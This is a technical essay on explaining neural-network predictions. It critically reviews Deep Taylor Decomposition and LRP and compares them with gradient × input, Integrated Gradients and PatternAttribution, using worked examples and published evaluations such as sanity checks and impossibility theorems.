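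In the supplement, Montavon and colleagues also compared their rules with LRP under several hand-picked settings. Some settings left relevance on the irrelevant digit, and others produced negative scores in the black background. The best setting varied between networks, while the deep Taylor heatmaps looked similar across networks without tuning. But they acknowledged that LRP's heatmaps were sharper and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. They could not explain these advantages and left the question to future work.

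## Deep Taylor Decomposition in deep networks: assumptions and objections

Deep Taylor Decomposition is easy to apply to a network with one hidden layer, because each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation and is therefore a known function of the pixels. With more layers, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, and there is no simple formula to expand. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand a substitute, called a relevance model, that estimates a neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below. They gave it the form of the one-layer network so that the rules they had derived for that network would still apply. They proposed two such models, only one of which needs training.

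### The two relevance models

The trained version, the min-max model, estimates the relevance of neuron $k$ as

$$\hat R_k = \sum_j \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad a_j = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ are the activations in the layer below, and $R_l$ are relevances the method has already computed higher up. Training adjusts $v$ and $d$ to minimise the average squared difference between $\hat R_k$ and $R_k$.

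The bias $a_j$ carries information from the higher layers. Suppose a neuron detects horizontal edges, and the picture shows a cat in front of a fence. The fence activates the neuron, but if the higher layers assigned the fence no relevance, a strongly negative $a_j$ keeps the estimate at zero. Because $a_j$ is never positive, the model meets the condition on biases from the one-layer derivation. The scores sum to the output only approximately, with an error that depends on how well the model fits. A large network would need many of these models, and training may not find the best fit.

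The training-free version starts from the relevance that the z⁺-rule gives neuron $k$ when it divides the relevances $R_l$ of the layer above:

$$R_k = x_k \cdot c_k, \qquad c_k = \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+}{\sum_{k'} x_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}\,R_l$$

The neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor $c_k$, which Montavon and colleagues treat as constant. The relevance is then $c_k \max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ik} + b_k)$, which is an ordinary ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by $c_k$. In every propagation rule, $c_k$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the one-layer rules carry over unchanged. The argument holds only if $c_k$ is never negative. The z⁺-rule guarantees this, so every layer except the first has to use it, while the first can use the w²-rule or the zᴮ-rule.

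The factor is not constant, since it contains the activations and the relevances above them. Montavon and colleagues say it depends only weakly on the activations. A top neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ is a counterexample. At $(3, 2)$ its output is 1, and the z⁺-rule gives all of it to $a_1$, so the factor is 1/3. With that factor held constant, the relevance of $a_1$ is $a_1/3$, which reaches zero only at $a_1 = 0$. The rule actually assigns $a_1 - a_2$, which falls three times as fast and reaches zero at $a_1 = 2$. The final scores still sum to the output, because the factor cancels whatever its value, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

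Sixt and Landgraf object that no global constant can exist, because a different input can produce a completely different output. They accept that the factor could be constant within one linear region. It is constant there under LRP's basic rule, where the factor is the gradient, but under the z⁺-rule in this example the factor is $(a_1 - a_2)/a_1$, which changes with $a_1$ even though the gradient stays the same.

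### Digits and photographs

Montavon and colleagues tested both models on the pairs of handwritten digits from their one-layer experiment. The new network summed the outputs of its 400 first-layer neurons in groups of four and passed the sums to a second layer of 400 neurons, which fed a single output. They trained a min-max model for the first layer to reproduce the relevances that the z⁺-rule had assigned in the top layer, then used the zᴮ-rule to propagate relevance to the pixels.

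With the extra layer, sensitivity analysis and a single Taylor expansion of the whole network gave noisy, incomplete heatmaps, and the single expansion lost relevance again. Both deep Taylor versions gave complete heatmaps that looked much like those for the one-layer network. The scores from the trained model nearly summed to the output, and those from the training-free version summed exactly, as the rules guarantee. Neither sum shows whether the z⁺-rule assigned the right relevances in the top layer. The trained model doesn't hold the factor constant, yet Montavon and colleagues found its heatmaps about as good as the others. This is some evidence that the assumption did little harm in this small network, although they compared the heatmaps by eye.

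For photographs, Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free version, on CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two networks trained on ImageNet. These networks have positive biases, although the derivation assumes there are none. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives a share of the relevance. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x_1)$, on which the z⁺-rule fails, the bias would receive all the relevance, leaving none for $x_1$. Relevance assigned to a bias never reaches the pixels, so the pixel scores may no longer sum to the output. They also skipped the networks' normalisation layers when propagating relevance backwards.

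The evidence consists of heatmaps for eight photographs and a close-up of a volcano. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two. They assigned little relevance to the grass behind the motorcycle and the lines above the cat. They did worse on sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the relevance went to the background. Montavon and colleagues attributed this to confusion in both the network and the heatmapping procedure, but had no way to separate the two.

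They did not measure anything in this experiment, such as how much removing the highlighted pixels lowers the output. They observed that CaffeNet and GoogleNet gave very similar heatmaps, and took this as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. But two networks would also give similar heatmaps if the method mostly reproduced structure in the photograph, as guided backpropagation does. One could test for this by computing a heatmap for a second class on the same photograph and checking whether it differs from the first.

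### Why the heatmap stops depending on the class

Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf made that comparison in *When Explanations Lie*. They computed heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph, using VGG-16 and LRP's αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which is the z⁺-rule. After they scaled both heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them had a size of only 0.000371, so the choice of class had almost no effect.

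Their explanation uses matrices. For a given image, the z⁺-rule multiplies the relevances of one layer by a matrix to get those of the layer below. Each column lists how one upper neuron divides its relevance among the lower neurons. The heatmap is therefore the relevance at the output multiplied by one such matrix per layer. These matrices have no negative entries, because the rule never assigns a negative share.

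Take a network with two neurons in every layer and the same matrix each time:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first upper neuron sends 80% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20% to the second, while the second upper neuron sends 30% and 70%. Now start with one unit of relevance, either all on the first top neuron (for "cat", say) or all on the second (for "dog"), and send it down:

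| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 5 | (0.613, 0.388) | (0.581, 0.419) |
| 10 | (0.6004, 0.3996) | (0.5994, 0.4006) |

Each layer mixes the relevances again and, in this example, halves the difference between the two explanations. After ten layers, the explanations of "cat" and "dog" differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The product of the layers' matrices is now nearly rank-one, meaning that its columns are nearly multiples of a single column. The relevance at the output can therefore change the overall strength of the explanation but hardly its pattern. Heatmaps usually don't show the strength either, because people rescale them before drawing them.

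*When Explanations Lie* proves that a sequence of non-negative matrices behaves this way if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. One can picture the columns of the first matrix as the edges of a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix only blends these columns, so the new ones lie inside the cone, and under the stated conditions the cone shrinks towards a single line. The theorem concerns infinitely many layers and does not establish how close a real network with 16 or 50 layers comes to this line. In simulations, the convergence was exponentially fast.

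Convolutional layers mix less than fully connected ones because each filter combines only neighbouring positions. If the filters are one pixel wide, positions never mix, and relevance converges separately at each position. Overlapping filters mix distant positions gradually, so relevance converges across the whole image more slowly than in fully connected layers.

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf replaced the relevance at some layer with random numbers and propagated it down to the pixels, using five random vectors for each of 200 images. If the resulting heatmaps point in the same direction, the layers above cannot have had much influence on the pattern. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every modified backward pass they analysed except DeepLIFT converged towards rank one. The usual LRP setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, although it allows negative relevance.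 Much larger values of α and β prevented the convergence but made the heatmaps noisy.

DeepLIFT does not converge because its positive and negative contributions can turn into each other as they pass back through the layers. When the researchers kept the two separate, DeepLIFT converged as well. LRP's basic rule also does not converge, because it equals gradient × input and the gradient contains weights of both signs.

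This result is awkward for Deep Taylor Decomposition because the non-negative matrices come from its positivity requirement. A heatmap from the w²-, z⁺- and zᴮ-rules can therefore fully satisfy Montavon and colleagues' test for consistency without depending on the layers that determine the class. This matters in practice because researchers had used the α = 1, β = 0 setting to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

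### Which root points the theory allows

The rank-one result concerns particular rules, so a defender could reply that the theory is sound and only needs better rules. Sixt and Landgraf therefore examined the theory itself, which they had noticed people citing as a reason to trust the heatmaps. They quote Holzinger and colleagues (2022), who wrote that LRP's theoretical underpinning makes it "a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

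Their analysis starts from the condition that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. They derive that the region available for a layer's root points is at most as large as the linear region of the part of the network above that layer. Expanding layer by layer would therefore not avoid the tiny regions that made a single expansion impractical.

That conclusion is too strict for networks with one hidden layer. In the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 2$, the first neuron's root lies outside the linear region of the whole function, because the second neuron switches off between $x = 2$ and that root. The expansion is still exact, because the first neuron does not depend on the second. The objection is stronger for deeper networks, because the relevance of a neuron in a lower layer depends on many neurons above it, and any of them may switch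 on or off before the root is reached.

The limit on the biases does not solve the problem either. It makes the zero input a root, but the example neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ is off there and has zero slope, so an expansion at zero would give both inputs zero relevance. The propagation rules avoid this by using roots on the neuron's boundary.

Sixt and Landgraf then checked where the roots fall. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases, and drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1. They computed the roots explicitly for LRP's basic rule, the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule and the γ-rule. The γ-rule, which some of LRP's developers proposed in 2019, increases the influence of positive weights by an adjustable amount γ. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. For the example neuron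 at $(2, 1)$, γ = 1 gives the root $(2.29, -0.29)$, between the basic rule's $(2.67, -0.67)$ and the z⁺-rule's $(2, 0)$.

For each root, they tested whether the network had the same gradient there as at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, though equal gradients don't prove that the points share a region. None of the four rules gave matching gradients for every root. With the γ-rule at γ = 1, the gradients matched for 38.70% of the roots. For 13.85%, the network's output was exactly the same at the root as at the input, so nothing had been removed from the prediction.

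Sixt and Landgraf wanted only to refute the claim that the roots always lie in the right region, and a single untrained network is enough for that. It does not show how often roots fall outside the right region in trained networks, although Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to get worse with depth. Their test may also count some harmless cases as failures, because it compares gradients of the network. The two-neuron example would fail the test even though its expansion is exact.

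### Constant roots and moving roots

Even if every root lay in the right region, the theory would leave a choice between root points that stay fixed and root points that move with the input. Suppose that, within each linear region, the roots of every layer are fixed. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the relevance is then

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Apart from the first term, this is gradient × input, measured from $\tilde x$ instead of from zero. A chain of two steps shows why. Let $f = 2a$ and $a = 3x$, and expand the first step around a fixed point $\tilde a$. The relevance of $a$ is $2(a - \tilde a)$, and its slope in $x$ is $2 \cdot 3 = 6$, whatever $\tilde a$ is. The fixed point drops out when one takes the derivative for the next layer, and the slopes multiply exactly as they do in an ordinary gradient.

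Using a fixed root in each region would require only one search per region, but it would give back the gradient, and Montavon and colleagues wanted a more stable explanation than that.

The result changes if the root moves with the activation. With $\tilde a = a/2$, the relevance of $a$ is $2(a - a/2) = a$, and its slope in $x$ is 3 instead of 6. In general, the scores one layer down depend on both the root's position and how fast it moves. The theory hardly restricts either, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify any explanation.

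The point $a/2$ is not a true root, since $f$ is not zero there, and one might hope that insisting on true roots would settle the matter. It does not. The even split already had a true root for the example neuron at $(2, 1)$, and so does every other non-negative division of the output. For any number $r$ from 0 to 2, the point

$$\tilde x = \big(2 - \tfrac{r}{2},\ 3 - r\big)$$

is a true root with both coordinates between 0 and 3, and expanding around it gives the relevances $(r,\ 2 - r)$. At $r = 0$, all the relevance goes to $x_2$, the input that lowers the output. If one allows arbitrary inputs and negative scores, the root $(51, 101)$ gives $(-98, 100)$.

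Sixt and Landgraf point out that, unlike Shapley values, Deep Taylor Decomposition is not uniquely determined by a set of axioms. They also regard the divide-and-conquer argument for expanding layer by layer as vague. Kindermans and colleagues suggest finding the direction from the data, which gives a reason for choosing one root over another. But *When Explanations Lie* found that the resulting method, PatternAttribution, also converges towards rank one, although it could not prove that this must happen.

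### Mixed rules and the CLEVR images

Some of the method's developers had themselves noticed that its heatmaps can fail to change with the class. Montavon, Samek and Müller warned in 2018 that relevance can lose its connection to the predicted concept as it moves down through the network, and recommended networks with few fully connected layers. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), including Samek and Binder, instead changed the propagation rules. Sixt and Landgraf describe this scheme, LRP-Composite, as using the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the z⁺-rule in the convolutional layers below. The resulting heatmaps do change with the class.

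The improvement comes from the difference between the two kinds of layer. The basic rule keeps positive and negative relevance in the layers where the network combines its features into a decision. Suppose the last convolutional layer covers the left and right halves of a picture and receives relevances of $(3, -2)$ for "cat" and $(-1, 2)$ for "dog". The convolutional layers mostly spread each relevance over pixels in the same half, so the two heatmaps stay different.

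Within each half, however, the z⁺-rule still produces nearly the same pattern for both classes. Sixt and Landgraf make this objection for a final convolutional layer with an 8 by 8 grid, where the upper layers can only brighten or dim the pattern on that grid. On ResNet-50, which has a single fully connected layer and a final 7 by 7 grid, *When Explanations Lie* found considerable convergence across the whole image even with mixed rules.

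Mixing rules also weakens the theoretical case. The basic rule fails the positivity requirement, so a mixed heatmap is no longer consistent by Montavon and colleagues' definition, and someone again has to choose a rule for each layer by hand. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP in which several of the method's developers tell users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable". This may be good practical advice, but Deep Taylor Decomposition was supposed to replace such choices with a derivation.

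Arras, Osman and Samek (2022) defended the z⁺-rule with evidence from *CLEVR-XAI*, a benchmark of computer-generated pictures of simple objects. The network receives a picture and a question about it. Because the pictures are computer-generated, the researchers know exactly which pixels belong to the object the question is about. They found that the rule highlighted the right objects particularly well, and suggested that the convergence might become serious only in networks with very many layers.

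Sixt and Landgraf rebuilt the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, close to the original's 93.3%. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and with heatmaps for a different question about the same picture. The highlighted area moved to other objects when the question changed, but changing the answer made no visible difference.

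The network's design accounts for both results. It attaches a numerical summary of the question, learned together with the image features, to every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 feature map. Positions that match the question therefore probably produce stronger activations, and the z⁺-rule assigns more relevance to strong activations. Sixt and Landgraf call this information leakage, which seems harsh, since the question is one of the network's inputs and ought to affect the explanation. The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network uses to answer. But if the last layers were retrained to answer "cube" wherever they had answered "sphere", the heatmap would stay the same, and a benchmark that checks only the object's location would not detect this.

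Sixt and Landgraf say that they see no way to repair the theory.

### LRP for transformers

In a transformer, the Taylor argument has a problem even before a root is chosen. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, using weights computed from those same tokens. The output is thus a product of two quantities that both depend on the input, and it is not linear in any region. Sixt and Landgraf mention in their proofs that the higher-order terms, which vanish in ReLU networks, do not vanish in transformers. Each further layer would add higher-order derivatives, and nobody knows how these behave in long chains.

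For example, if a weight $s = 0.5$ multiplies a value $v = 4$, the output is 2. Gradient × input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, so the scores total 4, twice the output.

Ali and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, avoid the double counting by treating the attention weights as constants on the backward pass. The value then receives 2 and the weight receives nothing. They treat the factor by which a normalisation layer rescales its input the same way. They argue that this restores conservation, which gradient × input breaks in these layers. The training-free relevance model also treats a factor that depends on the input as fixed, and it has a similar drawback. If a word matters because it draws attention towards another word, the method of Ali and colleagues assigns it no relevance for that effect.

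*AttnLRP* (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) sends relevance through the weights too. It splits the relevance of a product equally, so that the weight and the value in the example get 1 each. The attention weights come from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores $x_i$ into positive weights $s_i$ that sum to 1. For this step *AttnLRP* does use a first-order Taylor expansion, and the relevance of score $i$ becomes

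$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

where $R_j'$ is the relevance of weight $j$. The expansion is around the actual input, and a constant term absorbs whatever the linear part leaves over. This makes it closer to gradient × input than to Montavon and colleagues' method, because it involves no search for a point where the relevance is zero.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish et al., 2025) extends the rules to positional encodings, the part of a transformer's input that records token order. Earlier versions of the rules lost relevance there. Like Ali and colleagues, Bakish and colleagues argue from conservation.

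## Whether a foundation makes an explanation more accurate

The objections to Deep Taylor Decomposition concern its derivation, but a method with a faulty derivation can still give accurate scores. A method with a sound derivation may also be no more accurate than a heuristic, and in some networks the two give exactly the same scores.

### When the methods coincide

In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule equals gradient × input, and if the network has no biases, so does DeepLIFT with a reference of zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero joins them under the same conditions. Let $F$ be the class score of a ReLU network without biases, before conversion to a probability. Multiplying the input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every neuron's sum by $\alpha$, and therefore the output too. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ shows that the gradient is constant along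 the line from zero, so the average gradient in the formula is simply the gradient at the input:

$$
\begin{aligned}
F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)\ &\Rightarrow\ \alpha\,\nabla F(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\nabla F(x)\ \Rightarrow\ \nabla F(\alpha x) = \nabla F(x)\\
\mathrm{IG}_i(x) &= x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha \;=\; x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)
\end{aligned}
$$

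Without its bias, the example neuron is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$. Its output at $(2, 1)$ is 3, and all four methods give the attributions $(4, -1)$. With the bias of −1, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give $(8/3, -2/3)$, while gradient × input and LRP's basic rule still give $(4, -1)$.

In a bias-free ReLU network, then, the axioms behind Integrated Gradients cannot make its scores more accurate than those of gradient × input. Any advantage has to come from biases, from other layers that stop the output from scaling in proportion to the input, or from the final conversion to a probability. Such departures from proportionality occur in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues found that class scores flattened as a photograph approached full brightness, even before the conversion, whereas in a bias-free ReLU network they would have kept rising in proportion to the brightness.

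The z⁺-rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition uses in every layer above the first, does not generally join the others, because it ignores negative contributions.

### Removing features in groups

Where the methods disagree, one can set some features to zero and compare the fall in the output with the scores of those features. Ancona and colleagues used this comparison to define a property called sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of every set of $n$ features to sum to the fall in the output when all $n$ are set to zero. When $n$ is the total number of features, this property is completeness with a baseline of zero.

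No list of scores can satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ when features interact. The product $x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ falls from 1 to 0 if either input becomes zero, so sensitivity-1 requires scores of $(1, 1)$. It also falls by 1 if both inputs become zero, so sensitivity-2 requires the scores to sum to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the four methods and single-feature occlusion satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same scores.

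They then measured how close each method comes. For about a thousand inputs from each dataset, they drew 100 random sets of features of each size, up to about 80% of the input, and calculated the correlation between the sets' summed scores and the fall in the output. The networks classified handwritten digits, small and large photographs, and film reviews.

Occluding one feature at a time best predicted the effect of removing a few features, but its correlation with the measured effect declined as more features were removed together. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many features. They saw the same pattern when they removed pixels from a single image of a zero in order of their scores. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated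 Gradients ranking had the larger effect. For a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlations were nearly perfect, which suggests that the network treated each word almost independently.

Each method therefore does well when the test resembles its own definition. Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 by construction, and Integrated Gradients satisfies sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features. On Inception V3, the largest network tested, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a feature's effect. Although completeness fixes the sum of the scores, it did not make the individual scores reliable on this network.

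The experiments are also relevant to Deep Taylor Decomposition, although Ancona and colleagues did not test it. Removing pixels with negative scores raised the output, so these inputs contained evidence against the prediction, which the method's positivity requirement assumes is absent.

### A linear model with a known signal

Kindermans and colleagues argue in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that an explanation method should at least work on a linear model, the simplest neural network. Their data have the same form as the recordings of the two microphones, with a signal $y$ (the voice) and a distractor $d$ (the hum):

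$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The weights that recover the signal are again $(1, -1)$, and the distractor largely determines them. If the distractor entered the second input at twice the strength, as $x_2 = 2d$, the weights would become $(1, -0.5)$, even if the signal were unchanged.

On a linear model, the gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation all return the weights. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiply the weights by the inputs, so with $y = 1$ and $d = 3$ they give $(4, -3)$, as LRP's basic rule did for the microphones. LRP with α = 1, β = 0 assigns the whole output to $x_1$, but only because both inputs are positive. With $d = -3$, the inputs are $(-2, -3)$ and contribute −2 and 3 to the sum. The output is still 1, but this setting now assigns all of it to $x_2$.

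Their own method, PatternAttribution, calculates the signal's direction from the data:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}[y]}$$

Each input's score is the product of its weight, its entry in $a$, and the output, so the scores here are $(y, 0)$. In Deep Taylor Decomposition terms, the method treats the root point as an estimate of the distractor. For neurons followed by a ReLU, it estimates the direction separately for inputs that activate the neuron and inputs that do not.

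Whether $(4, -3)$ is wrong depends on what the user wants to know. The scores describe the model correctly, because the output would have been 4 instead of 1 if $x_2$ had been 0 instead of 3. PatternAttribution gives $x_2$ a score of zero, although the model uses it to remove the distractor. This violates sensitivity(a) for the baseline $(4, 0)$, which differs from the input only in $x_2$ but gives a different output. PatternAttribution can also give different scores for the same function on two datasets. Its scores suit a scientist who wants to know which microphone recorded the voice, but an engineer who wants to know what happens if the second microphone fails needs $(4, -3)$.

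Kindermans and colleagues also tested whether distractors matter in a real network. For every neuron in VGG-16, they removed the estimated signal from the neuron's input and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could predict the neuron's output, which it should do poorly if the estimate is good. They fitted the estimates and the linear functions on separate halves of the ImageNet training set and evaluated them on 50,000 other images. In the first layer, an estimate that assumes the signal lies along the weights, as the w²-rule does, removed some of the information. In higher layers, it was not much better than a random direction, while directions learned from the data removed much more.

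Results for whole heatmaps only partly matched those for individual neurons. Kindermans and colleagues replaced up to 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the patches that scored highest. The network's confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the two-part estimate for ReLU neurons. The simpler estimate, with one learned direction per neuron, had been much better than the w²-rule at isolating the signal in individual neurons, but it performed poorly in this test and appears to have done worse than that rule.

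### Shifting the inputs

A method can also fail because of a change that makes no difference to the prediction. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that values ran from −1 to 0. The two networks have the same weights. Only the biases in the first layer differ, by exactly the amount that cancels the shift:

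$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m, \qquad w^\top(x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1$$

Here $m$ is the shift. Every neuron has the same activation in both networks, and the gradients are equal. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the heatmaps should therefore be equal. They call this requirement input invariance, and the plain gradient and guided backpropagation meet it.

They then tried two less uniform shifts. The first added a checkerboard to every image. For the second, they calculated the shift that would make the gradient × input heatmap for one particular digit look like a cat, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The table shows which heatmaps stayed the same.

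| Method and reference point | Subtracting 1 | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | changes | changes | changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | changes | changes | changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | same | changes | changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, LRP's root at zero | changes | changes | changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution's root | same | same | same |

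In the last column, every heatmap that changed visibly showed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit.

The experiment makes an unstated change to the baseline, as the example neuron shows. Subtracting 1 from both inputs turns $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$ into $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1, 0)$. With a baseline of zero, the Integrated Gradients scores change from $(8/3, -2/3)$ to $(2, 0)$. The original neuron has these new scores with a baseline of $(1, 1)$, because the shift moves $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. For the digits, a baseline of zeros is a black image in the first network and a white one in the second.

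This suggests shifting the baseline together with the data. If the checkerboard shift were added to the original black baseline, Integrated Gradients would give identical scores in both networks. The baseline set to the darkest pixel value failed because it was uniform, while the shift varied across pixels. The test does not contradict implementation invariance, since the two networks compute different functions of the numbers they receive.

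The result for Deep Taylor Decomposition also applies less widely than it seems to. A root at zero gives LRP's basic rule, which Montavon and colleagues had rejected because it produces negative scores. The rules they recommended for pixels pass the test, because the w²-rule uses only the weights, and in the zᴮ-rule the shift cancels as long as the lower and upper bounds move with the pixels.

Integrated Gradients and Deep Taylor Decomposition can therefore handle these shifts, but only if the user knows which input means "nothing there". People who explain somebody else's network may not know how its designers preprocessed the data. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a viewer would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but could miss a similar error in the explanation of a sound or a text.

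### Replacing the weights or the labels

The opposite test changes the network so much that the explanation ought to change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, compares heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from the same network as its weights are replaced with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing general about how images relate to labels, so its explanations should not look like those of a network trained on the true labels.

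The gradient changed considerably in both tests. Guided backpropagation hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, as expected of a method that largely reconstructs the image. Its pictures changed with shuffled labels, but most of each digit still had positive scores.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers in Inception v3 had received random weights, and the ranking of the pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Multiplying the same picture by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives products that share the picture's dark areas and outlines, although their signs are unrelated.

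Satisfying the axioms does not prevent this problem, because they also hold for a random network. Integrated Gradients' scores correctly describe what the random network computes, but a person who looks only at the heatmap may still mistake it for a sensible explanation. Sundararajan and Taly replied in a 2018 note that Integrated Gradients passes the test if one compares signed scores instead of their absolute values. Adebayo and colleagues' own figures for signed scores support this claim.

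Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by the randomization test. Most of them had helped develop LRP, which scores badly on it. They first showed that a second test, which replaces the highest-scoring regions of an image with patches from a blurred copy, gives a different ranking. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified influential regions much better than the gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse on the randomization test.

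One reason for the disagreement is that noise does well in the randomisation test. A common way to compare two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ is the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the pixels of the two heatmaps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. A method that ignored the network and returned random numbers would pass. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may have the same cause.

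Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should not change completely when some of a network's weights are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, whatever their weights, so those pixels should stay irrelevant. Much of the output is also preserved in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When they gave random weights to one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after remained correlated. Strong activations also tend to keep contributing more than weak ones under random weights. For example, a neuron might receive two equally large groups of inputs, with every activation in one group at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their theorem, the chance that the weak group contributes more than a positive contribution from the strong group is at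 most about 3%.

These arguments explain why some similarity is legitimate, but they do not show that all of LRP's similarity is. Rank-one convergence, which is a fault of the method, would also produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the upper layers. The blurring test also favors methods that highlight edges, because blurring changes a photograph most at its edges. Guided backpropagation highlights edges whatever the class, which may account for part of its good result.

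Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should respond when the model changes, but they would use the test only to check whether it responds at all. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* adds that the outcome depends on the task and the data. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed on its purpose-built images with two objects, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

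### What complete and linear methods cannot tell a user

People often use attributions to answer practical questions about small changes. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no method that is both complete and linear can answer such questions reliably. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both methods of this kind. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the axiom of that name. It means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function.

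The problem appears even in a model with one feature, where completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. The table uses a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | output rises |
| $3x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | output falls |
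| $2x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | no change |
| $12 - 11x + 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 12 | 2 | −10 | output rises |

The first three functions have the same score, but each responds differently to a small increase in $x$. The first and last functions are identical for every $x$ above 1, but their scores are 2 and −10. A user who knows only the score and the baseline cannot tell whether to increase $x$.

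The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do. When the user relies on the scores to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, the worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds sum to at most 1, whatever rule the user applies. A coin toss also achieves a sum of 1. But the plain gradient gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change, as it does for all four functions in the table.

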